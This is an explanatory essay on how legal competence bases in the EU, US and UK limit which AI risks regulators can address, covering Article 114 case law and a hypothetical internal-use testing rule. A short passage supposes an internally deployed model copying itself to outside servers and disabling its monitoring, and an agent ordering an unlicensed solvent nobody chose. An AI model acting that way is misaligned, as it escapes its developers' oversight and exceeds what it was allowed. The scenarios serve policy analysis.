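# How a regulator's legal competence base limits which AI risks it can address

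## What a legal competence base is and how it limits a regulator

A legal competence base is the provision in a constitution, treaty or statute that authorises a public body to make or enforce a rule. A transport ministry that sets standards for brakes, or a data protection authority that fines a company, can usually point to such a provision. The provision normally has a purpose, such as keeping products safe or protecting consumers, which limits what the body can do with the power. Neither the treaties of the European Union (EU) nor the US Constitution mentions artificial intelligence (AI), so lawmakers who want to regulate it have to use powers granted for other reasons, and some AI risks fit those powers better than others.

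For example, the European Union's main AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), rests mostly on one article of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). That provision, Article 114, permits harmonisation (replacing differing national rules with common EU ones) for the sake of the internal market. A few of the act's rules on police use of biometric and profiling systems rest on Article 16, which concerns personal data. EU lawmakers cited Article 114 again when they amended the act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

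*Democracy and Legitimacy in the Shadow of Purposive Competence* (Davies, 2015) separates powers that a treaty defines by a field from powers that it defines by a goal. A power to make safety rules for trains covers only trains, but lawmakers may use it for whatever ends they like. A power to protect public order can cover trains, football matches and websites, provided the measure serves public order. The EU treaties contain both kinds: one provision covers the allocation of fishing opportunities, while Article 114 is defined by a goal, the functioning of the internal market. Davies worries about what goal-based powers do to democracy, since the treaty sets the goal before any debate begins. In AI regulation, such a power can cover almost any technology, but its holder has to justify each rule by a goal that may have little to do with why anyone wanted the rule. For example, a lawmaker who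 uses Article 114 because of concerns about engineered pandemics has to explain how the measure helps the internal market.

### The power to legislate and the power to regulate

Whether a legislature can pass an AI rule is a separate question from whether the laws it has passed give a particular regulator the power it now wants to use, though people often confuse the two. The answer to either one can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

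The EU treaties limit what the EU as a whole may do, and Article 13 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* limits each institution, including the European Commission (the EU's executive), to its own powers and procedures. In the US, the Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* (2016) explains that Congress has deliberately given federal agencies wide discretion through broad or vague statutes, and that a general law on agency procedure lets courts set aside unlawful agency actions. A regulator's statutory remit consists of the functions and powers that legislation gives it.

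Two bills in Congress show how narrow a regulator's remit can be. Both cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a rough proxy for capability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise that threshold by regulation but gives no power to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, Congress could bring those models under the law but, as the bill is written, the regulator could not. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

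### Where the EU, Congress and the UK Parliament get their powers

Under the principle of conferral, the EU may act only within the powers its member states have given it, to attain the objectives in its treaties. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out this principle and leaves every other power with the member states. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by Kaminski and Selbst, explains that the EU has no inherent powers because it is not a sovereign state. Its powers vary by subject. It alone governs trade and the euro, it shares power over consumer protection and the internal market with the member states, and it can only support what they do in industry, culture and tourism. However, the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, has accepted that some powers follow from the express ones or from the EU's objectives even though no treaty spells them out, according to *Implied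 powers*, an entry in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. Kaminski and Selbst also observe that a great many issues now count as regulation of the internal market, and they compare this growth to that of US federal power over commerce.

Congress, too, has only the powers that a written text, the Constitution, gives it. Article I lists most of them, including the power to regulate commerce among the states, known as the commerce power. The list ends with a clause allowing laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the other powers, but the Congressional Research Service stresses that this clause is not an independent grant of power. As an example of a law that exceeded Congress's powers, it cites *United States v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use the commerce power to ban guns near schools, because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity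 that substantially affected interstate commerce. The states, by contrast, keep all powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the federal government nor forbids to them.

The UK has no such list. UK Parliament's *Parliament's authority* describes Parliament as the supreme legal authority, able to create or end any law, and courts generally cannot overrule it. The constitutional law blog Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words / Parliamentary sovereignty* (2014) repeats a well-known example in which a statute ordering the killing of all blue-eyed babies would be valid law, and politics and the conscience of legislators are what prevent it. In *Jackson v Attorney-General*, some judges hinted that courts might refuse to recognise an act that abolished judicial review, though in the blog's view it would take a very brave judge to do so. The UK's devolved legislatures and regulators do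 not have Parliament's freedom. Courts can examine whether a public body made its decision lawfully, as the human rights explainer BIHR's *Separation of Powers, Parliamentary Sovereignty & the Rule of Law* sets out. A UK regulator may therefore lack a power that Parliament could grant it at any time.

### Four ways a base limits what a regulator can reach

A legal competence base limits a regulator most obviously through annulment. Davies notes that the Court of Justice may annul an EU law if no treaty article authorises it, and *Lopez* is the American counterpart. Annulment comes after years of drafting and negotiation, and it can remove rules that companies and regulators already rely on.

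Drafters know this, so they choose triggers (the events that switch a duty on) and definitions that tie the law to its legal base. This second kind of limit is much harder to see from outside. In the European Union's AI Act, many duties begin with placing on the market (making a product, AI system or model available in the EU for the first time) or putting into service (supplying an AI system for first use, including the provider's own use). The act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but its definition of them excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk from the most capable of these models, and its definition includes the words "having a significant impact on the Union market". The definition covers risks to public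 health or public security through their impact on that market.

American drafters do the same with a different phrase. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and defines both the developer and the outside organisation that checks its work as entities operating in such commerce. A narrow trigger does not always reflect a narrow power, however. The U.S. Senate bill bans deployment by developers who do not take part in a federal testing programme, but it defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover use inside the company. Yet the same bill requires anyone who takes steps to start a training run for a system intended for commerce to join the programme. Its sponsors evidently thought that Congress could regulate activity well before release,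 so the gap in the ban looks like a policy choice.

A regulator's competence base can put a whole field beyond its reach. Under Article 2, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, the AI Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and leaves national security powers with the member states. *Recital 24*, a part of the act's preamble available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) TEU, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not who uses it, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. A system that its maker sells for both military and civilian purposes stays within the act. The blog post *The AI Act National Security Exception* finds that EU legislators went against earlier EU case law when they wrote the exception. If so, they excluded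 more than their competence base required. The post also raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the act's scope back in line with that case law.

A law that rests on a limited power can also stop governments with wider powers from acting. According to Recital 1 of the European Union's AI Act, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. Lawyers call it pre-emption when a higher level of government displaces a lower one's rules in this way. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier argues that the development of the most advanced models is a matter for the US federal government alone, and that federal inaction does not entitle the states to step in. Frazier argues from the founding of the republic and treats the confused later case law as a distraction,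 so this is more a proposal about how to read the Constitution than a report of what courts have held. On that reading, a risk could go unregulated because the only government entitled to regulate it had not acted.

### Missing, unused and restricted powers

When people say that a government "can't" regulate an AI risk, they may mean that it lacks the power, that it has the power but has not used it, or that it has the power but must respect some right or procedure when using it. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

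The Congressional Research Service distinguishes two kinds of limit on Congress's power. An "internal limit" comes from the wording of the grant itself, as in *Lopez*. External constraints come from elsewhere in the Constitution, namely the position of the states, the separation of powers and individual rights. For example, Congress can regulate goods that cross state lines, including pamphlets, but the First Amendment would still prohibit a ban on distributing political pamphlets across those lines. Article 5 TEU has a similar structure. Conferral sets the limits of the EU's powers, and two further principles govern their use. Under subsidiarity, the EU should act outside its exclusive powers only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Under proportionality, it should do no more than the aim requires. An EU measure can fail on either ground even though the EU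 had the power to act.

Unused powers are the easiest to overlook because, from outside, they look like missing ones. The law has the same gap whether a legislature could not pass a bill or could have but never did. The same gap can also be a missing power at one layer and an unused power at the other. Suppose a UK regulator has no authority to inspect an AI company's training runs. The regulator lacks the power, but Parliament has an unused power to grant it by statute. If the EU lacked a power at the treaty level, gaining it would require a treaty amendment, which is much harder to achieve. A restricted power may need neither a statute nor a treaty amendment, only a better-designed rule, such as one with a narrower ban or a right of appeal.

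### Three risks and a rule to test

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. A small manufacturer might tell an agent to keep its warehouse stocked. The agent reads the firm's email, compares suppliers, signs up for accounts and pays invoices. It then orders a solvent that nobody chose and that the firm has no licence to store. As Kaminski and Selbst describe it, the core of the AI Act assumes that one party develops a system and another uses it for a particular purpose. An agent that picks its own intermediate steps doesn't fit that assumption neatly.

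Catastrophic misuse means people using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Frazier points to bioweapons, which AI has made easier for malicious people to create and use while defences have lagged. For example, a person with some laboratory training who wants to release a pathogen could get a model to supply the steps they could not have worked out alone. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, it counts only assistance that is not publicly available.

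Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human control in ways people cannot readily reverse. Suppose a company runs a new model on its own research computers and has never offered it to a customer. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the model is ever released. The model copies itself to rented servers elsewhere and disables the software that monitors it. By the time staff notice, they cannot find all the copies. Legislators have not settled on a definition of loss of control. The House bill refers to a model evading the control of its developer or user, and ties this to the same casualty and damage figures. The U.S. Senate bill includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when a user asked for three. The escaped copies differ from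 the chatbot's error because they are hard to reverse.

A hypothetical rule, called the test rule here, helps to compare regulators' powers. Under it, no developer may use a highly capable model, even internally, until the model passes an independent safety test. Because the rule covers internal use, it applies even when there is no sale, customer or border crossing, which powers over markets, consumers and trade usually depend on. The rule is not far from real proposals. The House bill would require large developers to publish a framework covering, among other things, how they decide whether to use a model internally, and licensed outside organisations would assess the very largest developers. The Senate bill would make participation in testing compulsory, with fines of at least $1 million a day, but its ban does not extend to use inside the company. The discussion below covers whether any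 existing power would support the test rule in the EU, the US and the UK in turn, starting with the EU's power over its internal market.

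## The EU's internal-market power and the test courts apply

Because Article 114 TFEU sets a goal and names no particular field, the EU can use it to harmonise almost anything it can link to the internal market. Marusvić notes in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that this flexibility has led to complaints of "competence creep". The limits on this power come mostly from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

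Under those judgments, an Article 114 measure must genuinely help remove obstacles to trade between member states or distortions of competition. If it does, lawmakers may give health, security or another public interest as much weight as they like, but the measure must still be proportionate and respect subsidiarity. A member state can ask the Court to annul a law that fails any part of this test, and a company can usually challenge it through a national court.

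### Obstacles to trade and distortions of competition

In 1998 an EU directive banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. Germany sued, and the CJEU annulled the whole directive in *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* (2000), usually known as *Tobacco Advertising I*. The Court had never annulled a law for exceeding the EU's power to harmonise, according to *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), a journal article on a later, related case.

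The EU's lawyers could easily show that national advertising rules differed, but the Court required more. National laws differ on countless subjects. If any difference or abstract risk of an obstacle were enough, the EU could legislate on all of them and judges would have nothing to review.

Marusvić explains that *Tobacco Advertising I* allows the EU to act even before national laws diverge, if obstacles are likely to emerge and the measure is designed to prevent them. In *Inuit II*, a later case about seal products, the Court added that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation behind it, without naming or counting the member states whose rules cause the problem. Recital 3 of the AI Act takes this approach, noting that some member states have "already explored the adoption of national rules" and warning that diverging rules may fragment the market.

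*Vodafone* (2010) shows that little evidence of future divergence between national laws may be enough to justify EU legislation. Mobile operators challenged an EU regulation that capped the price of calls made abroad. These calls cost customers an average of €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the underlying wholesale service. Regulators and consumer groups across the EU had complained about the prices for years. The Court upheld the caps, accepting that governments were under pressure to act and would probably do so in different ways, which would distort competition and disrupt a cross-border market.

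The EU can also legislate to remove distortions of competition, but only appreciable ones. In *Tobacco Advertising I*, the Court accepted that differing sponsorship rules could cause sports events to move from one country to another, considerably affecting the businesses around them. It dismissed the claim that advertising agencies in permissive countries earned more than their rivals elsewhere, because it considered that effect too remote and indirect. Almost every national rule affects somebody's costs, so without this threshold the EU's power would have hardly any limit.

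### Whether the measure removes the obstacle

The 1998 tobacco directive failed mainly because much of it did nothing for trade. A common rule would help publishers sell magazines across borders, because a magazine with cigarette advertisements might be legal in one country and illegal in the next. But the directive also covered posters, cinema advertisements, and branded parasols and ashtrays in cafés, and banning these does not make it easier to sell anything in another country. The directive also let member states keep stricter rules, so even a product that complied with it had no guarantee of free movement.

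The Court objected to the breadth of the ban. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Annulment of the Tobacco Advertising Directive*, the Court considered that the EU could have prohibited some forms of tobacco promotion, such as advertising in newspapers and magazines or sponsorship of sports events. The Court annulled the entire directive because separating out the valid parts would have required it to rewrite the law.

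In 2003 lawmakers adopted a narrower directive on tobacco advertising in the press, on radio and online, and on tobacco sponsorship with cross-border effects. Germany sued again, this time for partial annulment, according to the opinion of the Advocate General, who gives the Court non-binding advice before it decides. Germany argued that most newspapers are local and never leave the country. In *Tobacco Advertising II* (2006), the Court upheld the directive, ruling that an internal-market law does not need an actual link to cross-border trade in every situation it covers, so long as the law as a whole improves the conditions for trade. The directive also barred member states from blocking publications that complied with it.

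Together, the two cases gave drafters a fairly clear method. The law should target things that cross borders, guarantee free movement for whatever complies, and leave out bans with no plausible connection to trade. It may also cover some purely local cases.

### Safety as the real reason for a market law

After terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen, the EU tightened its rules on civilian firearms. Kirst (2020) explains that lawmakers used Article 114 to amend a 1991 directive on acquiring and possessing weapons. The attacks had not revealed a problem with trade in rifles. The Czech Republic, supported by Hungary and Poland, asked the Court to annul the amendment.

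The Czech government argued that the amendment's main aim was public security and that the treaties provided no basis for its prohibitions, according to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence*. Article 84 TFEU lets the EU support member states in preventing crime but rules out harmonising their laws for that purpose. In effect, the Czech government was arguing that the EU had used its market power to get around this exclusion.

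In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the CJEU rejected every Czech argument. It assessed the amendment together with the original firearms directive, not alone as the Czech government wanted. The original directive had already opened up trade in firearms, subject to safeguards. Kirst notes that, in the Court's view, lawmakers had merely adjusted the balance between free movement and security. According to the CJEU's summary of the judgment, the EU may adapt an Article 114 law to a change in circumstances even if that law has already removed every obstacle in its field. The Advocate General had reached the same result with slightly different reasoning. A CJEU (2019) press release reports the view that the directive affected crime prevention but did not harmonise it "in any material sense".

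Marusvić reads *Tobacco Advertising I* as barring reliance on Article 114 where a law's real purpose lies elsewhere and harmonisation is only incidental, and suggests that one could object similarly to the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights. This fairly reflects the judgment's warning against circumventing the treaties. But the Court also accepted in that judgment that public health could be a decisive factor once a law met the market conditions, and the firearms judgment makes it hard to defeat a law by pointing to its supporters' motives. A challenger has a better chance by showing that the law achieves little for the market. Concern about AI catastrophes would therefore not disqualify an Article 114 law, even if it were the only reason anyone had proposed it.

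When the Court has to choose between treaty articles, it identifies the law's main purpose from objective factors, chiefly the law's aim and content. A law with one main purpose needs one legal base, but a law with two inseparable aims, neither secondary, may need two, provided the legislative procedures for those bases are compatible.

The choice of treaty article can matter a great deal politically because different articles have different voting rules. When Denmark challenged the EU's minimum wage directive, one of its arguments was that the directive belonged partly under a treaty provision on the collective defence of workers. Laws under that provision require unanimity in the Council of member-state ministers, so Denmark could have vetoed the directive. The Court concluded that the directive's main provisions concerned working conditions, according to the CJEU's digest of the judgment,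 and laws on working conditions need only a qualified majority.

### Proportionality and subsidiarity

An EU law that passes the market test can still go too far, but in fields that involve complex political and economic choices, the Court normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate for its aim. In *Vodafone*, the operators complained that the EU had capped retail prices when it could have capped only the wholesale prices that networks charge each other. The Court answered that lower wholesale prices might never have reached customers. It also gave weight to the regulation's expiry after a few years and accepted that consumer protection could justify substantial losses for some companies.

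In the firearms case, the Czech government pointed out that the Commission had proposed the amendment without an impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that usually accompanies a major proposal. The Court decided that lawmakers had enough other evidence. Lawmakers still need evidence, but being able to act without an impact assessment helps them regulate fast-moving technology, since a thorough assessment of a new class of AI models could be out of date by the time the Commission published it.

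Subsidiarity is seldom a serious obstacle to an Article 114 law, because no member state can remove the differences between its own law and those of its neighbours. In *Vodafone*, for example, a national regulator could not easily control what a foreign network charged for carrying a traveller's call. The harder test comes earlier, when the EU has to show that the differences matter for the market.

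### Creating agencies and giving them powers

A rule about AI testing also needs somebody to do the testing. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws. The UK, then a member state, challenged the creation of the European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA), which lawmakers had set up to give expert advice on cybersecurity. It argued that the power to harmonise laws did not include setting up new EU bodies, and that giving advice did not harmonise any laws.

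The Court disagreed in its 2006 judgment. It held that the EU may create a body to help carry out harmonisation, for instance in a technically difficult field where non-binding support seems useful. The body's tasks must be closely linked to the subject of the harmonising laws. ENISA qualified because the EU already had common rules on electronic communications.

In 2012 the UK brought another, harder case, this time challenging an emergency power over short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back more cheaply. The EU had given the power to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) after the financial crisis. ESMA could ban short selling throughout the EU, overriding national regulators and binding individual traders directly. The Advocate General advised that Article 114 did not support the power, but the Court upheld it in 2014, reasoning that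 common emergency rules would prevent national regulators from responding to the same crisis in conflicting ways.

ESMA could act only if a threat to the financial system or the orderly functioning of markets had cross-border implications and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, its measures lapsed unless it renewed them, and courts could review its decisions. These limits satisfied an older line of case law, beginning with *Meroni* in 1958, under which EU institutions may not give an agency broad discretion to make policy.

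An EU agency could therefore probably run safety tests on AI models under Article 114 and forbid the use of a model that failed. Lawmakers would have to specify which capabilities the agency tested for and what counted as failure. An agency that decided for itself how much catastrophic risk society should accept would be much harder to defend. The EU could reduce this problem by leaving the final decision to the Commission. The AI Office, which Marusvić describes as central to overseeing the AI Act, is already part of the Commission and focuses on general-purpose models.

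### Where the limits still bite

The EU won every Article 114 case described above after *Tobacco Advertising I*, but the minimum-wage judgment of 11 November 2025 suggests that judges still enforce limits on the EU's powers, although it did not involve Article 114.

The EU's minimum wage directive rested on Article 153 TFEU, which lets the EU legislate on working conditions. Article 153(5) excludes pay from that power. The Court interpreted the exclusion narrowly, as covering only direct interference with pay, not every measure connected to it. It upheld most of the directive, including a requirement that member states with a minimum wage have clear criteria for setting it.

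But the Court annulled three passages in Article 5, as the CJEU's digest sets out. The first was a list of four elements that national criteria had to include, such as the purchasing power of the minimum wage and long-term productivity. The second was a reference to this list in a paragraph that lets member states decide how much weight to give each criterion. The third barred countries that adjust their minimum wage automatically, for example in line with prices, from letting the adjustment lower the wage. In the Court's view, the compulsory list and this prohibition both interfered directly with pay.

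The difference seems to come from which power each exclusion limits. Article 153(5) limits the power the EU was using, whereas the exclusions for crime prevention and public health limit the EU's specific powers in those fields. The Court has let lawmakers pursue the same aims through Article 114 when a genuine market purpose exists. The treaties contain no exclusion for AI safety. The closest is Article 4(2) TEU, which reserves national security to the member states.

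Hungary relied on that provision when it challenged the European Media Freedom Act, an Article 114 regulation that protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. In July 2024 it asked the Court to annul the whole act or, failing that, several parts of it, and made ten pleas, which are summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Hungary v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2024). Hungary argued that the act's true aim was to promote democracy and the rule of law, that differences between national media rules did not justify using Article 114, that the act intruded on national security, and that it did not identify the obstacles to trade it was meant to remove.

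Liberties, a campaign group with no right to intervene before the Court, answered these arguments in *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). It argues that political interference has forced some media companies out of national markets and that state support for friendly outlets makes competition unfair. Those are recognisable internal-market problems. Liberties also argues that democracy is a precondition for a free market, but this reasoning is too broad. A market also needs good schools and honest judges, and the EU cannot harmonise everything that a healthy economy depends on.

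It is unclear whether Hungary's action survived the country's change of government. Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as prime minister on 9 May 2026 (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). The case was pending in January, according to Liberties, and Cole still listed it without an outcome at a conference the day before Magyar took office (2026, *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services*). Wahl's chronology of legal developments in Hungary, which runs to mid-August, mentions no withdrawal.

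Hungary's new government has dropped other lawsuits. At Hungary's request, EU judges closed two of its cases about military aid to Ukraine in November 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ*, 2026). Poland had earlier abandoned a challenge to the legal base of EU rules on gas demand, according to MLex (*Poland drops EU legal action backed by Hungary over gas demand-reduction rules*, 2025). If Hungary also drops its media case, the Court will lose an opportunity to explain how far Article 114 extends into democracy and national security, and the AI Act's drafters will have less guidance than they might have had.

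### Does Article 114 support the test rule?

The test rule would forbid developers from using a highly capable model, even internally, until it passed an independent safety test. Neither the tobacco cases nor the firearms case concerned a product that its maker might never sell, so whether the internal-market power covers the rule depends on whether the reasoning in those cases extends to such a product.

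The best argument in favour is that, if the EU does nothing, differing national rules could disrupt the internal market. Suppose France requires an independent test before internal use, Ireland requires only a notification, and Poland requires nothing. A developer with researchers in all three countries could not give them the same model on the same day. It might move its research to Poland, as a sports event might move to a country with looser sponsorship rules. If it later sold the model across the EU, it might have to repeat tests under different national standards. A single EU test would prevent this, provided a model that passed could be used and sold in every member state without another test of the same risks. Under the firearms case, it would not matter that lawmakers mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes.

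The firearms case supports the test rule in two other ways. First, the directive regulates who may possess a weapon as well as who may sell one, so an Article 114 law can govern what people do with a dangerous product even when no sale takes place. Second, if lawmakers added the test rule to the AI Act, which is already an Article 114 law, the Court would probably assess the rule as part of that act. Lawmakers could then argue that they were adapting existing safeguards to more capable models, even if the act had already removed the obstacles to trade.

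The argument against EU competence is that a model running only on its developer's computers has not entered any market. It resembles the café ashtray more than the magazine. A gun owner acquired the gun from someone, usually through trade, but a developer that trains a model for its own research has not acquired the model from anyone. National laws on internal use might differ, but a mere difference is not enough. Lawmakers would need a reason to expect laws on internal use in particular, and Recital 3 of the AI Act refers to national rules on AI more generally. The distortion of competition might also be small if the test cost little compared with training the model.

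In 1990 the EU adopted two biotechnology directives on different legal bases. It used its internal-market power for the directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, which included placing them on the market, and its environmental power for the directive on using genetically modified micro-organisms in contained settings such as laboratories. This suggests that lawmakers saw a difference between a product on its way to market and dangerous work in a contained setting. The internal-market power may still have been broad enough to cover laboratories, since no court decided the point.

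On balance, the argument in favour is stronger for a rule that covers models on their way to the EU market. Internal use is then an early stage in a commercial product's life, and a dangerous model can do harm then as well as after release. The rule could probably also cover developers who say they have no plans to sell. Plans change, and an exemption based on them would be easy to exploit because a developer could use a model internally for a year and face the test only after announcing a release. *Tobacco Advertising II* allows a law to cover some situations with no link to trade of their own, and preventing evasion of a market rule is a good reason to include them.

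The argument against using the internal-market power is stronger for a separate law covering only models that will never leave the company. The justification for such a law would have to rest almost entirely on the relocation of research and the cost of compliance, and it could not rely on the market purpose of the rest of the AI Act. This is awkward for safety, because an escaped model is no less dangerous if its developer never meant to sell it.

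Even the stronger version would need careful drafting to be proportionate. Developers have to run a model to test it, so a ban on all internal use before the test would make the test impossible. The rule would need an exception for evaluation under secure conditions, a capability threshold high enough to exclude ordinary research, and a deadline for the testers. It would also have to exempt models that a member state uses exclusively for national security.

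## How product-safety law shapes what the EU AI Act covers

In 2022 the national officials negotiating the AI Act asked the Council's lawyers which treaty articles it should rest on. The draft covered software for police and courts, and Article 87(2) TFEU lets the EU legislate on police cooperation. Lawmakers can use Article 114 only when no more specific treaty article fits, so they would have had to use Article 87(2) if it fitted the act. The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) concluded that Article 87(2) did not fit and that Article 114 did.

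The lawyers based this on the draft's aim and content. None of its stated aims concerned public security. It did not oblige police forces to use AI, and it left it to member states to decide in national law whether a force could use a high-risk system. The high-risk list included software for police, schools, employers and critical infrastructure, all under largely the same rules. The lawyers called the draft a "product safety framework" and compared it to EU laws on machinery and medical devices. They also cited the firearms judgment, in which the Court had accepted that common safety rules for dangerous goods help the market.

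Real-time facial recognition in public places was harder to treat as product safety, because the draft restricted when the police could use it. The lawyers thought these restrictions protected personal data, so the act also needed Article 16 TFEU. The final act uses Article 16 for its law-enforcement rules on remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and risk assessments of individuals, according to Recital 3 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

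This second legal base affects where the rules apply. The market rules bind Ireland and Denmark as they do every other member state. But because both countries have special arrangements under the treaties, the restrictions on real-time identification do not bind their police where the two countries are outside the related EU rules on police cooperation.

The opinion is legal advice to one of the institutions negotiating the law, not a court ruling. Its reasoning is convincing for high-risk systems, where the act resembles machinery law. But the lawyers did not discuss general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and the chapter that lawmakers then negotiated for such models looks much less like product-safety law.

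### A hiring tool under the product-safety rules

How the EU AI Act treats a system depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. Software made to rank job applicants is high-risk because recruitment is on the act's high-risk list. Uses that the provider does not specify are harder to regulate. As Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the act also lets a provider decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk. A tool that profiles people cannot be exempted this way, but one that only puts CVs into a standard format might be. If busy employers then interviewed whoever came first in the file, the formatting tool would in effect be ranking applicants without any of the high-risk safeguards. Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose their own methods for measuring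 risk and their systems end up in a lower category than they should.

The ranking tool must also meet the act's essential requirements, which include data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. The act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition works fairly well for a machine that might cut off a finger, but it is much harder to apply to software that makes older applicants slightly less likely to get an interview. Gasiola and colleagues found that neither the act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines set out a method for calculating risk.

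Engineers need technical standards to turn such broad requirements into tests. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, are preparing them through a joint committee, and a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Kaminski and Selbst describe the act as a "legal exoskeleton" around these softer standards. Standards work best for risks that engineers already know how to measure. A committee can agree on how to test whether the tool crashes, but it has no special authority to decide the political question of how large a gap between men's and women's rejection rates is acceptable.

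The standards are also late, which was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A ranking tool already on the market when the rules start to apply will not have to comply unless its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

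Before selling a new tool, the company must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the requirements. The company does this itself for recruitment software, and among the listed uses only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Because the assessment covers one product at a time, it can easily miss harm that comes from many organisations using the same product. If two hundred employers buy the tool, an applicant it misjudges may struggle to find work anywhere, even though the tool passed its assessment. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives hiring as an example of how errors in one widely adopted model can spread through whole institutions.

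The company then adds the CE mark, the symbol on toys and kettles throughout Europe, and can sell the tool in every member state. The mark shows only that the tool meets the requirements. The act mostly leaves it to the buyer and to national law to decide whether software should rank people at all.

After the sale, market surveillance authorities can investigate the tool, demand corrections and take it off the market, and the company must report serious incidents to them. This system is better suited to exploding batteries than to biased hiring, because a single rejection doesn't look like an incident. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, but Kaminski and Selbst note that the act gives individuals no right of redress. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance, according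 to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### Combining product safety with rights

Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the act as a hybrid of two traditions in EU law, product safety and fundamental rights protection. They warn that combining the two may not work unless the law accounts for their structural differences.

The act's treatment of emotion recognition shows one such difference. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The software may be identical in the prohibited and permitted uses, and intrude on the worker just as much. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a legitimate purpose justifies the exception. A product test can establish whether the software works, but a rights test also depends on why someone wants to use it and whether that reason is good enough. The software's maker may not know the reason,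 and an assessor who examines the software before its sale cannot work it out from the code.

The two traditions combine better when the harm is an identifiable output. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban's purpose is to protect dignity and prevent abuse, yet the Omnibus rests on Article 114 alone, and the ban is written like product law. A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so without adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

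### Military and national-security uses

The act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for national-security, military or defence purposes. This exclusion is based on Article 4(2) TEU, and for military systems the act's preamble also cites international law as a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force. The Omnibus did not change the exclusion.

The act still covers police work. An intelligence service could use a face-matching tool to look for foreign spies without following the act, but if it lent the tool to detectives investigating a burglary, the act would apply. The act therefore covers public security but not national security, although a terrorist attack threatens both. The exclusion matters most for AI that companies build only for armed forces. If such a system attacked the wrong target, or spread from a military network to a hospital's computers, it could do as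 much harm as a civilian product, but the act would not have required its maker to assess those risks.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a model with thousands of business customers stays within the act even if a defence ministry also buys access. The position of a model that a company builds solely for a ministry is less clear, but the act's general provision that it does not affect national security powers would probably exempt it.

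### Duties that depend on capability

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the product-safety approach does not work for it. The same model might write poems, rank job applicants and explain how to culture bacteria. The act therefore requires every provider of such a model to document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

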